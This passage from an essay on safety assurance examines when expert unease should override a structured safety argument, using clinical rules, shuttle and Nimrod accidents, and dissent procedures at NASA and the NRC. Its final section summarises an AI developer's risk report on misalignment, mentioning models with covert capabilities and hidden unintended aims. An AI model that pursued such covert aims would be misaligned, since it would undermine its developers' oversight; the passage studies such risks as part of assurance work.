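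These officers may have had good reasons that an accuracy score leaves out. The score counts a rearrest for a minor offence the same as a rearrest for rape, and an officer may want closer supervision for someone whose next offence, however unlikely, would be terrible. Closer supervision may also have prevented some offences, which would make the overrides look unnecessary. Even so, the officers were recording a higher level of risk when they may have meant that a mistake would do more harm. An assessor can avoid this confusion by writing "I think a flaw is unlikely, but the consequences would be so bad that I want another search" instead of exaggerating the doubt.

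Many of the officers' decisions also seem to have been based on the type of case. If officers raise the category of nearly everyone convicted of a certain offence, they are following a second rule that nobody has tested against outcomes. An assessor who is uneasy about every system that uses machine learning may be doing the same thing.

### What carries over to safety assessors

These numbers do not apply to judgments about safety arguments. The likelihood ratio of 25 comes from Flemish doctors who see many sick children and usually learn within days how each one fared, and even other doctors have not matched it.

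The medical studies suggest that an expert's feeling is better used as an input to the method than as a rival to it. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a four-question rule for ruling out serious infection in children. One question is whether the clinician has a gut feeling that something is wrong, and the others concern breathlessness, a high temperature, and diarrhoea in children of a certain age. If any answer is yes, serious infection is not ruled out. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%. The doctor still supplies the feeling, but the rule fixes in advance what happens next, so nobody has to decide under pressure whether to act on it. Grove and Meehl were content for a formula to include a skilled clinician's impression, as long as the formula was used to combine it with the other information.

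Assessors could also find out more about their own accuracy. Where outcomes are too rare to score, Strigini proposes testing for qualities any good judge should have: reaching the same verdict on the same evidence twice, not changing it because of irrelevant additions, and doing well on easier predictions in the same field. For example, an assessor of level crossings could write down before each second hazard search whether it will find anything new. Weather forecasters are well known for giving probabilities that match what happens. Strigini cites an explanation that attributes this to their working conditions more than to talent, since they forecast often, soon see the result, and are scored on it by their employers.

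False alarms would be much easier to measure than missed flaws. Suppose an assessor reviews forty cases and records any unease, and further investigation then finds all forty sound. The assessor would have recorded unease about roughly two of them at a false alarm rate of 5%, and about twelve at 30%, so a few years of honest records would usually be enough to distinguish the two rates. That difference was enough to reverse the decision about the crossing. Measuring how many flawed cases the assessor catches would take far longer, because if only one case in fifty hides a serious flaw, forty or fifty reviews will include about one. An employer could speed this up by planting faults in practice cases, although assessors who know there is something to find will probably look harder than usual.

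## What do accident and launch records show about doubts that were set aside?

Few organisations keep such records of their assessors, so people who argue about overrides usually argue from famous accidents. Investigators of the losses of two space shuttles and a Royal Air Force Nimrod closely examined how people had handled doubts beforehand. NASA also left an unusually full account of a 2006 shuttle launch that two of its most senior officials had opposed in writing. The launch went ahead and the mission ended safely. These four cases are good evidence of how organisations handle doubt, but much weaker evidence of how often doubters are right.

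### Challenger: a doubt without numbers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where two rubber O-rings were supposed to form a seal. Much of what people know about the night before comes from testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

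On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). The engineers feared that cold, stiff O-rings would move too slowly to seal the joint as the pressure rose. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

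The engineers therefore had a stated reason and some evidence for it. After the 53°F flight, Boisjoly had inspected the boosters and found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so others on the call disputed that temperature made the difference. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". He had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back.

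NASA's formal process required each contractor to certify its hardware in writing, and higher levels of management then reviewed the certificates. Everyone had finished this by mid-January, and none of the paperwork mentioned the O-ring problem. NASA also had a list of conditions for launch, but it included no minimum temperature for the joints. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new condition on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He also had some evidence from two tests at 30°F in which an O-ring sealed in time, though in a test device and not in a real joint. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

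Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, a senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. They reasoned that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second would seal the joint if the first did not.

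Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it ended up trying to prove the opposite. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that even the accident would not have proved this, because five of the seals had held. Under the rule Bloomfield and Rushby later proposed for defeaters, the engineers would not have needed proof. Once they stated their doubt, the claim that the joint was safe in the cold would have been unsupported until somebody answered that doubt.

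The people with the most authority over the launch never considered the doubt. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to report it to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, or to Jesse Moore, the official above Aldrich. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

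### Columbia: a request for evidence

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a case study by NASA (2011). Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, so they asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted this as the first of three requests. NASA never obtained the pictures. On 1 February, during re-entry, very hot air entered the wing through a hole made by the foam, destroying the shuttle and killing all seven astronauts.

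These engineers wanted to find out whether their doubt was justified, not to stop anything, like the level-crossing assessor who asks for the hazard team's working papers. Other people thought they already knew the answer. The day after the launch, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance wrote in an e-mail that the material on the wing's leading edge was "extremely resilient to impact type damage" and that the debris did not look big enough to be a serious threat.

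In October 2002, foam from the part of the tank that later shed foam onto Columbia hit a booster on another flight. Managers had always classified such losses as in-flight anomalies, but this time they chose a less serious category, and NASA's readiness review for the next flight formally accepted that foam was not a safety-of-flight issue. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, had attended that review without questioning the reasoning. With Columbia in orbit, she looked at the reasoning again and wrote to the shuttle programme manager, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that she was mostly asking what the foam strike would mean for the next launch. NASA was trying to launch a space station component by 19 February 2004, and its schedule had no slack.

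The requests for pictures failed in several ways. The New York Times (2003) reported that NASA officially withdrew one informal request, that an official at headquarters turned down an offer of help, and that Ham said she had never learned of the requests. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that an engineer, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed to ask whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing and got no answer. In testimony published by SpaceRef, NASA explained that it could have had pictures if it had declared the matter urgent, but "We had no basis upon which to determine urgency". The engineers needed the pictures to show that the matter was urgent.

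The case for taking pictures depended only on a reasonable chance that they would help save the crew. Nobody can be sure that they would have, and the journalist Tim Furniss, reporting before the Board had finished its work, described their effect on the outcome as unknown.

### Nimrod: a conclusion that came before the argument

Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, after refuelling from another aircraft, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had already completed a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* summarises. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

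Haddon-Cave, who led that inquiry, published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "riddled with errors" and wrote that it had missed the key dangers. He put much of the blame on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look for dangers, and the safety case became paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts his description of the work as "archaeological", in which the people preparing the safety case collected old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe and did little fresh analysis. Haddon-Cave also criticised the Ministry and QinetiQ for not asking intelligent questions.

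In both shuttle accidents, people raised a doubt and others set it aside. With the Nimrod, the main problem was that so few of those involved doubted the aircraft at all. That makes the Nimrod an awkward example for anyone who wants holistic judgment to have more influence. The written argument was bad largely because the people who wrote it had already judged the aircraft favourably as a whole and wrote a case to match, so there was no independent argument for their judgment to override.

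Haddon-Cave regarded the safety case as the best opportunity to prevent the Nimrod crash. BAE Systems replied that "The cause of the accident will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Even if BAE was right about the cause, that would not excuse a safety case that missed obvious risks.

### STS-121: opposition on the record

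In June 2006, NASA was preparing the shuttle Discovery for STS-121, the second flight since the loss of Columbia. On the first, in 2005, a one-pound piece of foam had broken off the fuel tank, and NASA had since removed the kind of foam ramp that shed it. It had kept 37 smaller ramps, called ice/frost ramps, which stop ice from forming on metal brackets. The largest piece known to have come off one weighed about a tenth of a pound. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) explains that computer models allowed for pieces twice that size, which could destroy a shuttle if they broke off at the worst time and place.

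NASA's engineers rated this risk "probable/catastrophic", meaning that a catastrophe was probable over about 100 flights with the same ramps. No shuttle had ever flown with a system formally in the "unacceptable risk" category. At the end of a two-day readiness review on 17 June, Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, both voted "no-go". Both men crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on the certificate they were to sign and added handwritten notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Scolese wrote that he remained no-go because NASA might lose the vehicle, but would not appeal because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station. O'Connor's note was similar. O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said jointly in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*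 that NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight but was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

O'Connor told reporters he thought the risk was "just barely" unacceptable, and that he had voted no-go partly to make sure the decision went to the top. The shuttle programme had no authority to accept a risk in this category, but NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, did. Griffin attended the review and formally accepted the risk, overriding the engineers' rating while following the procedure.

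Griffin gave his reasons the same day, in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). He did not believe the catastrophe was "probable", because shuttles had made 114 flights with these ramps and neither of the two losses was due to them. He wanted a better design, but wanted to be sure it was better. His worry was reasonable, because Spaceflight Now reports that a large piece of a redesigned ramp had blown off in a wind tunnel, while the old design shed very little. NASA likewise warned in a fact sheet (2006) that an untested change could add uncertainty instead of reducing risk.

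Griffin's other reasons concerned the consequences of launching and of waiting. Foam could damage the shuttle on the way up but would not stop it from reaching orbit, where the crew could inspect it. If it was unfit to return, they could live on the space station for about 82 days, and NASA expected to be able to launch a rescue shuttle within about seven weeks. The shuttles would retire in 2010, so a delay could mean rushing several flights in the final year. Griffin said he was accepting a risk to the vehicle and the programme but not to the crew, and that if NASA lost another shuttle he would look for a way to close the programme down.

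The flight history is the weakest of these reasons. If the ramps had a one-in-a-hundred chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, roughly what the engineers' rating implied, there would still have been a 32% chance of 114 flights without such a loss (0.99¹¹⁴), so the record is weak evidence against the rating. Nor could anyone explain the record. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran the review, came uncomfortably close to arguing that the shuttle was "safe anyway" when he said that something in the physics seemed to be protecting it, "but we don't know what that is".

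The refuge on the space station is a much better reason, because it would limit the harm even if Griffin was wrong about the foam. It also has a flaw, since the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps. O'Connor acknowledged that NASA would have no time to change them and would have to think hard before launching that shuttle.

Discovery flew in July and returned safely. At a briefing in August, managers said that the tank had lost about an average amount of foam and none of the big pieces they feared (SpaceRef, *Transcript of NASA STS-115 Post-Flight Readiness Review Press Conference*, 2006). O'Connor and Scolese voted "go" for the next flight, with the same kind of ramps. O'Connor explained that the reasons for accepting the risk in June still applied and that nothing on Discovery's flight had contradicted them.

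### Argument, judgment and channel

Three different things can go wrong before an accident, and not all of them involve people refusing to listen. The safety argument's stated grounds may not support its conclusion, people may use poor judgment in weighing what they know, or a doubt may never reach someone with the power to act on it. Fixing one of these problems may do little to fix the others.

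The Challenger teleconference is the best-known case of doubts failing to reach the people who decide, and several officials testified that they would have opposed the launch if they had known what the engineers thought. But the Rogers Commission traced the accident back through years in which NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In July 1985, after a primary O-ring had failed to seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the managers above him did not know. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) presents the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for people gradually coming to regard an anomaly as normal, "the normalization of deviance". Better communication on 27 January might have saved Challenger that day, but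 unless it had also changed people's minds about the joint, a shuttle with the same joint could have flown in warmer weather on the same argument.

Communication can also fail without anyone hiding anything. After a first, shorter call with Thiokol that afternoon, one Marshall manager understood that the company wanted a delay, while Reinartz thought it was only raising questions. The next morning, there was ice all over the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, feared that the ice might fly up and damage it. Rockwell's head of shuttle work wanted NASA to understand that launching was unsafe. His representative told the meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly", but the NASA managers present did not take this as a recommendation against launching. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains that NASA now expects a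 formal dissenter to bring "a well-supported argument", which should at least make the dissent clear.

In the Columbia accident, the safety argument failed before communication did. Ham could see that the reasons for tolerating foam were poor, but the readiness review had accepted them anyway. The requests for pictures then got lost, though they might not have been enough even if they had reached managers, who already believed that foam was harmless. A better way to report doubts would have helped even less with the Nimrod, because there were so few doubts to report. That safety case needed somebody to look for dangers, which is an independent adviser's job.

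The channel for dissent worked on STS-121, because the two opponents put their position in writing before the launch to Griffin, who had to accept the risk. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, saw this as evidence that NASA's culture had changed since Columbia, and he may well have been right. But it does not show that Griffin weighed the risk correctly, since a manager can listen to every objection and still make a bad decision.

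### What such cases can prove

NASA set aside two doubts from contractors before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's on the evening of 27 January and Rockwell's the next morning. Both concerned conditions that no shuttle had flown in before, and neither came with numbers. Thiokol's engineers were right about the O-rings. The Rogers Commission found that the ice Rockwell was worried about had not caused the accident, but it called the decision to launch despite it questionable and complained that NASA again seemed to want proof of danger. Few people outside NASA would have heard of either doubt if the O-rings had held.

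Accident reports give a biased sample of objections because they leave out the ones that came before safe flights. Suppose engineers object before 300 of 1,000 launches, their objections predict accidents no better than chance, and 2% of launches end in an accident. Then 6 of the 20 accidents will follow an objection, and in each of those 6, investigators will find an engineer who gave a warning and a manager who ignored it. To discover that the objections did not predict accidents, someone would also have to count the 294 that came before safe flights and notice that the accident rate was 2% with or without an objection.

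Boisjoly deserves more credit than the engineers in this example because he named the part that would fail and the condition that would make it fail. That is much harder to get right by luck than a general worry about a launch. But we can't tell from one correct prediction how many equally specific ones were wrong. NASA's training message *Dissenting Opinions* (2016) draws its lesson from mishaps that happened after people's "technically sound differing views" never reached decision-makers. This is a good reason to listen to dissenters, but it doesn't show how much weight to give their views.

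Hindsight also makes the doubts look clearer than they were. Before the accident, there had been leaks on both a cold flight and a warm one, and Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying at normal temperatures. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued strongly for a delay. Yet according to Hardy, McDonald also asked his colleagues to consider that the second O-ring would be in position to seal, and Hardy took this as support for launching. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, told the Commission that he would have had a different attitude with "the testimony that I have heard here this week", but that testimony was given after the shuttle had been destroyed.

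Hindsight is hardest to avoid when nobody wrote down their reasons at the time. Green, McNaught and Saddington (2022), in *Engineering maintenance decision-making with unsupported judgement under operational constraints*, studied three cases from rail, aerospace and military aviation in which engineers had to rely on their own judgment because there was no time for analysis. They warn that if the risk assessment exists only in someone's head, it becomes hard to trace how the judgment led to the outcome. By contrast, Griffin and his two opponents explained their reasons before STS-121 flew, so critics can judge those reasons as they stood in June 2006.

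The safe landing adds little to those reasons, just as twenty accident-free products were weak evidence about Strigini's imagined expert. If one observer had put the chance of losing Discovery to foam from the ramps at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10, the safe landing would favour the first estimate by only 1.1 to 1, while a loss would have favoured the second by 10 to 1. One accident can therefore be much stronger evidence about a risk than one safe flight, although an accident can also follow a sensible decision. The flight's measurements were more useful than its safe return, because they showed NASA when and how the foam came off.

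Individual cases are better for refuting rules than for measuring how reliable people are. Challenger is evidence against ignoring a doubt until the doubter can quantify it, and the Nimrod is evidence against treating a long record of safe service as sufficient. STS-121 is less useful. A rule that any no-go vote from the head of safety must stop a launch would have grounded a flight that turned out to be safe, but this doesn't show that the rule would do more harm than good over a hundred flights.

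Assessing doubts that were set aside would require knowing how often people had voted no-go and what happened next. At the June 2006 briefing, a reporter asked the panel how many times a shuttle had flown after such recommendations. Nobody offered a count, but Hale remembered at least one earlier no-go, from a manager who wanted to stop and fix a subsystem.

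## Are dissent and overrides recorded in safety-critical industries?

NASA probably still could not give that reporter a count, although it has had a formal procedure for objections since the loss of Columbia. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two such procedures and publishes some figures on their use. Both organisations record dissent, meaning an employee's disagreement with a decision that someone else has the power to make. The level crossing assessor has that power, so an override by the assessor need not involve dissent. Whether the override is recorded depends on what people write down during an ordinary safety-case review.

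### Formal Dissent at NASA

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to have an engineering authority with no responsibility for a programme's schedule or costs. Hyde and colleagues explain that NASA applied the idea to all its programmes, not only the shuttle. It now has three kinds of Technical Authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Their authority comes from NASA's Administrator through a separate chain of command, and their funding does not come from the programmes they oversee. A lead engineer who refuses to waive a technical requirement therefore does not depend on the project manager for money.

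The governance directive that NASA (2020) issued, and amended in 2023, gives employees three choices when they assess a decision. They can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. To qualify, the disagreement must be substantive, and the employee must judge that the decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. The procedure then has four steps:

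1. The dissenter explicitly asks NASA to record the disagreement and resolve it as a Formal Dissent.
2. The two sides write down together which facts they agree on, then set out their positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present this jointly to the next level of management, which decides.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the process or the outcome can appeal to the level above, and if necessary all the way to the Administrator.

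Any authority that rejects the dissent while an appeal is pending has to explain why, both to the dissenter and to its own superiors. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reviewed dissent procedures at six federal agencies in *Stifling Dissent* (2020) and reports that NASA usually puts the disputed decision on hold during the appeal. A manager may go ahead anyway, but only by acknowledging the risk and accepting responsibility for it, so the override can be traced to a named person.

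A Formal Dissent needs a clear rationale, and NASA's directive excludes "vague or unyielding opposition". The crossing assessor could not have used the procedure before learning that the hazard log came from a single template. The rule therefore leaves the earliest warnings outside the formal system. Hyde and colleagues write that NASA has no agency-wide definition of informal dissent and expects projects to handle it as part of daily work. Technical Authorities should seek out people who may disagree with a decision and try to resolve the disagreement before anyone files a Formal Dissent. An engineer with a vague worry may well be taken seriously this way, but only a Formal Dissent requires a Technical Authority to ensure that the result is documented.

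Strong disagreement sometimes goes unrecorded. Hyde and colleagues use the word "churn" for disputes that drag on without resolution. The most common kind they describe begins when a programme accepts a technical risk. People keep objecting strongly, but nobody files the Formal Dissent that would force a decision.

Even the dissents that people file are hard to count. POGO found that NASA had no central collection of them and did not require managers to report them, so they were scattered among its centres and levels of management. Nigel Packham, who managed the flight safety office at Johnson Space Center, told POGO that at least two had reached the Administrator. Two that he helped with took between four and seven months.

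### Two procedures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC separates objections to drafts from objections to settled positions. The NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* describes a non-concurrence as a formal disagreement by an employee who has a role in writing or reviewing a draft document. Employees and contractors can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) to challenge a position the agency has already established. If the NRC regulated level crossings, an engineer reviewing the draft approval of the new controller could file a non-concurrence, but would have to file a DPO once the approval was final.

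A staff member's non-concurrence can reach the people who make the decision. In a paper asking the agency's commissioners to approve changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff wrote that they had considered an alternative view from a non-concurrence about one of the proposals.

A DPO takes longer. The employee should first try to settle the matter informally, and may then file in person or through a colleague who keeps the employee's name secret. The NRC normally appoints a panel of three people who know the subject and, where possible, work outside the chain of command involved. One should come from a list the employee suggests. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, reads documents, interviews staff and writes a report. Under the NRC's (2023) directive, a senior official then decides, gives the employee the reasons and sets dates for any follow-up. The employee can appeal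 to the executive director for operations, the agency's top career official, or to the commissioners if the office concerned reports directly to them. The NRC keeps the file and may publish it if the employee asks.

Two other agencies have a rule for officials who reject reviewers' advice. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review of the NRC's procedures, reports that an official at the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre who decides against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. POGO reports that the Department of Energy requires such an official to get approval from someone more senior. These rules come closer than NASA's or the NRC's to recording overrides themselves, because they apply when a decision departs from a structured review's recommendation.

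### What the filings reveal

Employees and contractors filed 28 DPOs between 2004 and 2014, according to the NRC. The agency issued 24 decisions on DPOs in that time, and one filing was withdrawn. Twenty-eight filings is very few for an agency that makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. Non-concurrences are more common. POGO puts the averages for 2010 to 2018 at almost 15 non-concurrences and just over three DPOs a year.

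Few filings could mean that colleagues settle most disagreements early, or that people are afraid to file. In a staff survey that the NRC reported in 2014, only 15% said they would be unwilling to use the DPO process, but 18% worried that using it could affect their careers and another 46% were unsure. Troy Pruett, a manager who filed a DPO, later complained that senior executives had called DPOs "nuclear bombs".

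People who have filed dissents give mixed reports. In 2013, the NRC surveyed the 12 DPO filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said that managers had heard their views, seven said that the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. The survey missed filers who had left the agency, who may have been less satisfied. POGO cites a 2016 survey in which every respondent who had filed a DPO reported some harm from it, such as exclusion from meetings or a change of duties. In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents who had filed a non-concurrence said they had received a worse performance rating because of it. These groups were small, and the answers describe what people believed had happened, which doesn't establish that managers retaliated. Such beliefs can still discourage others from filing.

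A DPO can change what the NRC does. In 2019, an employee objected to the agency's position on a reactor fuel issue, lost at first and appealed. The NRC then clarified its policies, and the executive director credited the employee with several important changes. POGO found few public success stories of this kind across the six agencies, but several of them publish almost nothing about their procedures, so other successes may have gone unreported. POGO writes that policy changes are "not uncommon" results of dissent at the NRC, which publishes more than most.

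Harrison's review warns against measuring success by the number of filings, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Harrison also concludes that nobody can measure how often NRC staff settle disagreements in the ordinary course of their work. The published figures cover filings, decisions and satisfaction, but not whether the danger the dissenter feared turned out to be real, which anyone deciding how much weight to give a dissenter's judgment would want to know. A changed policy is some evidence that the dissenter had a point, because it shows that managers found the objection useful, but a rejected objection may also have been right.

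### Eleven days instead of months

Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the NRC revised both procedures in March 2026 to make them much faster. Congress had told the agency that a dissent should affect its schedule in proportion to the safety significance of the issue, and an executive order had called for a more efficient NRC. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also recommended scaling the response to safety significance.

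| | Non-concurrence | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee disputes | A draft document | An established position |
| Working days before the revision | 59 | 135 (a goal the NRC often missed) |
| Working days the NRC now aims for | 11–15 | 11–21 |

The NRC hopes to save this time in several ways. A new screening tool ranks each dissent by safety significance, and the more significant ones get more resources. Staff check whether the agency has already answered the same objection. Reviewers now work only on the dissent until they finish, instead of fitting it around their normal duties. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the issues raised are "not all that safety significant" and that the reviews will be just as thorough. By then, employees were using the two procedures about ten times a year or less.

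The revision does more for the managers who decide dissents than for the people who file them, because slowness was mainly the managers' complaint. When Harrison sorted more than 400 concerns about the procedures, the people who filed dissents worried mostly about whether the process worked, while those who decided them worried mostly about the effort it took. A faster answer can still help the dissenter. According to POGO, most DPOs between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, by which time a decision may be hard to reverse.

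The screening tool also requires somebody to judge how much an objection matters before anyone has investigated it. That is easy when the dissenter says that a pump will fail. It would have been harder at the level crossing, where the assessor's first definite observation was that all the entries in the hazard log had nearly the same wording. A screener could reasonably have ranked that as a matter of style. The NRC has tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 working days. The process can therefore be quick, but two cases are too few to show whether the answers are as good as before.

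Recording dissents lets outsiders request them. In September 2026, while the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray wrote to request every non-concurrence and DPO about the changes, along with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

### What assessors of safety cases write down

Assessors of ordinary safety cases also have rules about records, but these mostly concern the verdict. In Britain, a project may engage an independent safety assessor, who reviews the case and reports to the client. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), which several British engineering institutions support, requires the assessor to document the conclusions and justify them with argument and evidence. Formal communication about safety must also be in writing,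 so an assessor who makes a point by telephone might confirm it by e-mail. The assessor's plan must include a way to raise concerns above the assessor's usual contacts. The client may comment on draft reports but cannot veto them.

The working group is more relaxed about what happens before the verdict. It suggests raising potentially important concerns early and informally, in conversation or by e-mail. If the client supplies drafts of the safety case, the assessor may review them, but these reviews inform the assessment of the final version and are not part of it. This is sensible advice for getting problems fixed, since a company would much rather hear about a weak hazard log well before the crossing opens than in the final week. But it means that the assessor's most important doubts can be raised and resolved before the official assessment begins.

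Assessors may also avoid open overrides because they must justify their conclusions. An assessor who rejects a safety case because of unease they can't explain has no argument to put in the report. Asking the company for another test needs much less justification and delays approval just as effectively.

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases, from industries including cars, aviation, defence and rail. They had an average of 16 years' experience in assuring systems. All 19 relied on some form of review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Only five described checking step by step whether the argument's premises supported its conclusion, which is roughly what Assurance 2.0 expects of an assessor. One interviewee was uneasy about how much depended on review, saying "we put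 a lot of store in peer review".

Twelve of the 19 had used defeaters and generally found them valuable. One said their organisation had been writing a safety case for each release of its product when it tried searching for doubts for the first time. It found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, around 12 of which were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests how much an ordinary review can miss.

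Some interviewees were unsure what to do with a defeater after resolving it. Some thought that leaving it in the case, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, added to confidence. But some worried that readers unfamiliar with the method would see a list of admitted problems and criticise the case unfairly. A company that wants approval therefore has a motive to delete the record of its doubts, even if it handled them all well.

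Only six of the 19 interviewees mentioned using the results of a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system. More often, they used the results to communicate with managers and other interested people. Six may be an undercount, because the questions were open and people may have mentioned only what came to mind, and because only five had ever had the role of approving a case. Diemert and colleagues also recruited people through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession. Still, there seems to be a gap between judging how far to trust a safety case and deciding to use the system, and that decision may often depend on something besides the written assessment.

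### How an override can leave no trace

An override can go unrecorded when it takes the form of requests for more evidence. Suppose the assessor of the level crossing can find no fault in the case but is still uneasy, and asks the company for tests on wet rails. When the results are good, the assessor asks for tests with longer trains, and then for a second opinion on the hazard log. These are satisfactory too, and by then the unease has faded, so the assessor signs. The extra evidence may have justified that confidence, or the assessor may simply have got used to the crossing. Either way, the assessor withheld approval for several months from a case that had passed review, which is an override to stop. But the file shows only three requests, three satisfactory answers and an acceptance, as it would if the assessor had noticed three specific gaps.

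An override can also go unrecorded if it happens before the company submits the case. The assessor might read a draft and mention by phone that the hazard log seems too neat. The company asks a second team to search for hazards, and that team finds one the first team missed. The company adds a safeguard and submits a case that passes review. The assessor's doubt was justified and may have prevented an accident, but the only sign of it is an extra entry in the hazard log. Gohar and colleagues' form for documenting defeaters would preserve the doubt only if someone had filled it in.

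Overrides to proceed can be even less visible. If the company's test reports are thin, an assessor who has always thought well of the company may call them sufficient. A later reader can't easily tell whether the assessor applied the usual standard or lowered it. A colleague who thinks the assessor was too generous may support the decision anyway, as NASA's second choice permits, and then the file contains no dissent either.

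Much of this is good engineering. Safety improves when people raise problems early and fix them without a quarrel, and requiring a form for every passing doubt would probably make people keep their doubts to themselves. But doubts resolved without a record are missing from any later count of how often assessors' doubts were right, which limits what everyone can learn from them.

No study that Diemert and colleagues discuss has measured how often overrides go unrecorded. Their own interviews were about methods for assessing confidence, and the five earlier surveys and interview studies they compare them with covered other subjects, such as why companies adopt safety cases and how they manage evidence. It is plausible that assessors rarely record overrides, given how much the rules leave to informal discussion and how little anyone gains from writing down a doubt that has gone away. This is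 an inference, not a finding, and it would be hard to test. Diemert and colleagues point out that real safety cases often contain confidential information, so researchers have trouble obtaining even the finished versions. To detect an override of the kind described here, they would also need the drafts and some account of what people said on the phone.

The missing cases could seriously distort an assessor's track record. In the earlier example, the assessor was uneasy about 57 cases out of 1,000, and 8 of the 57 had a serious flaw. Suppose the company quietly fixes 4 of those flaws at the draft stage, and the unease about 45 of the 49 sound cases fades after a few more tests. The assessor formally refuses the remaining 8 cases, of which 4 are flawed. Anyone reading the files would conclude that the assessor's doubts were right half the time, when they were right only 14% of the time. The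 files would also omit half of the flaws that the assessor's unease had helped to find.

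## When do AI developers let holistic judgment decide?

At a level crossing, one organisation writes the safety case and another decides whether to accept it. The companies that build the most capable AI systems do both jobs themselves. Their experts assess a new model, their executives decide whether to release it, and the public sees only the reasoning the company publishes. These companies openly rely on judgment. It is harder to tell when that judgment overrides a structured safety argument, because often there is no such argument that would have led to a different decision.

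### Is there an argument to override?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published at least one argument that an assessor could review step by step. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report breaks the argument about the risk of catastrophe into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third, which has four supporting claims, is that unnoticed misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, corresponds to the level-crossing company's claim that its log lists every hazard. Someone who accepted all eight claims and still refused to go ahead would be making an override to stop.

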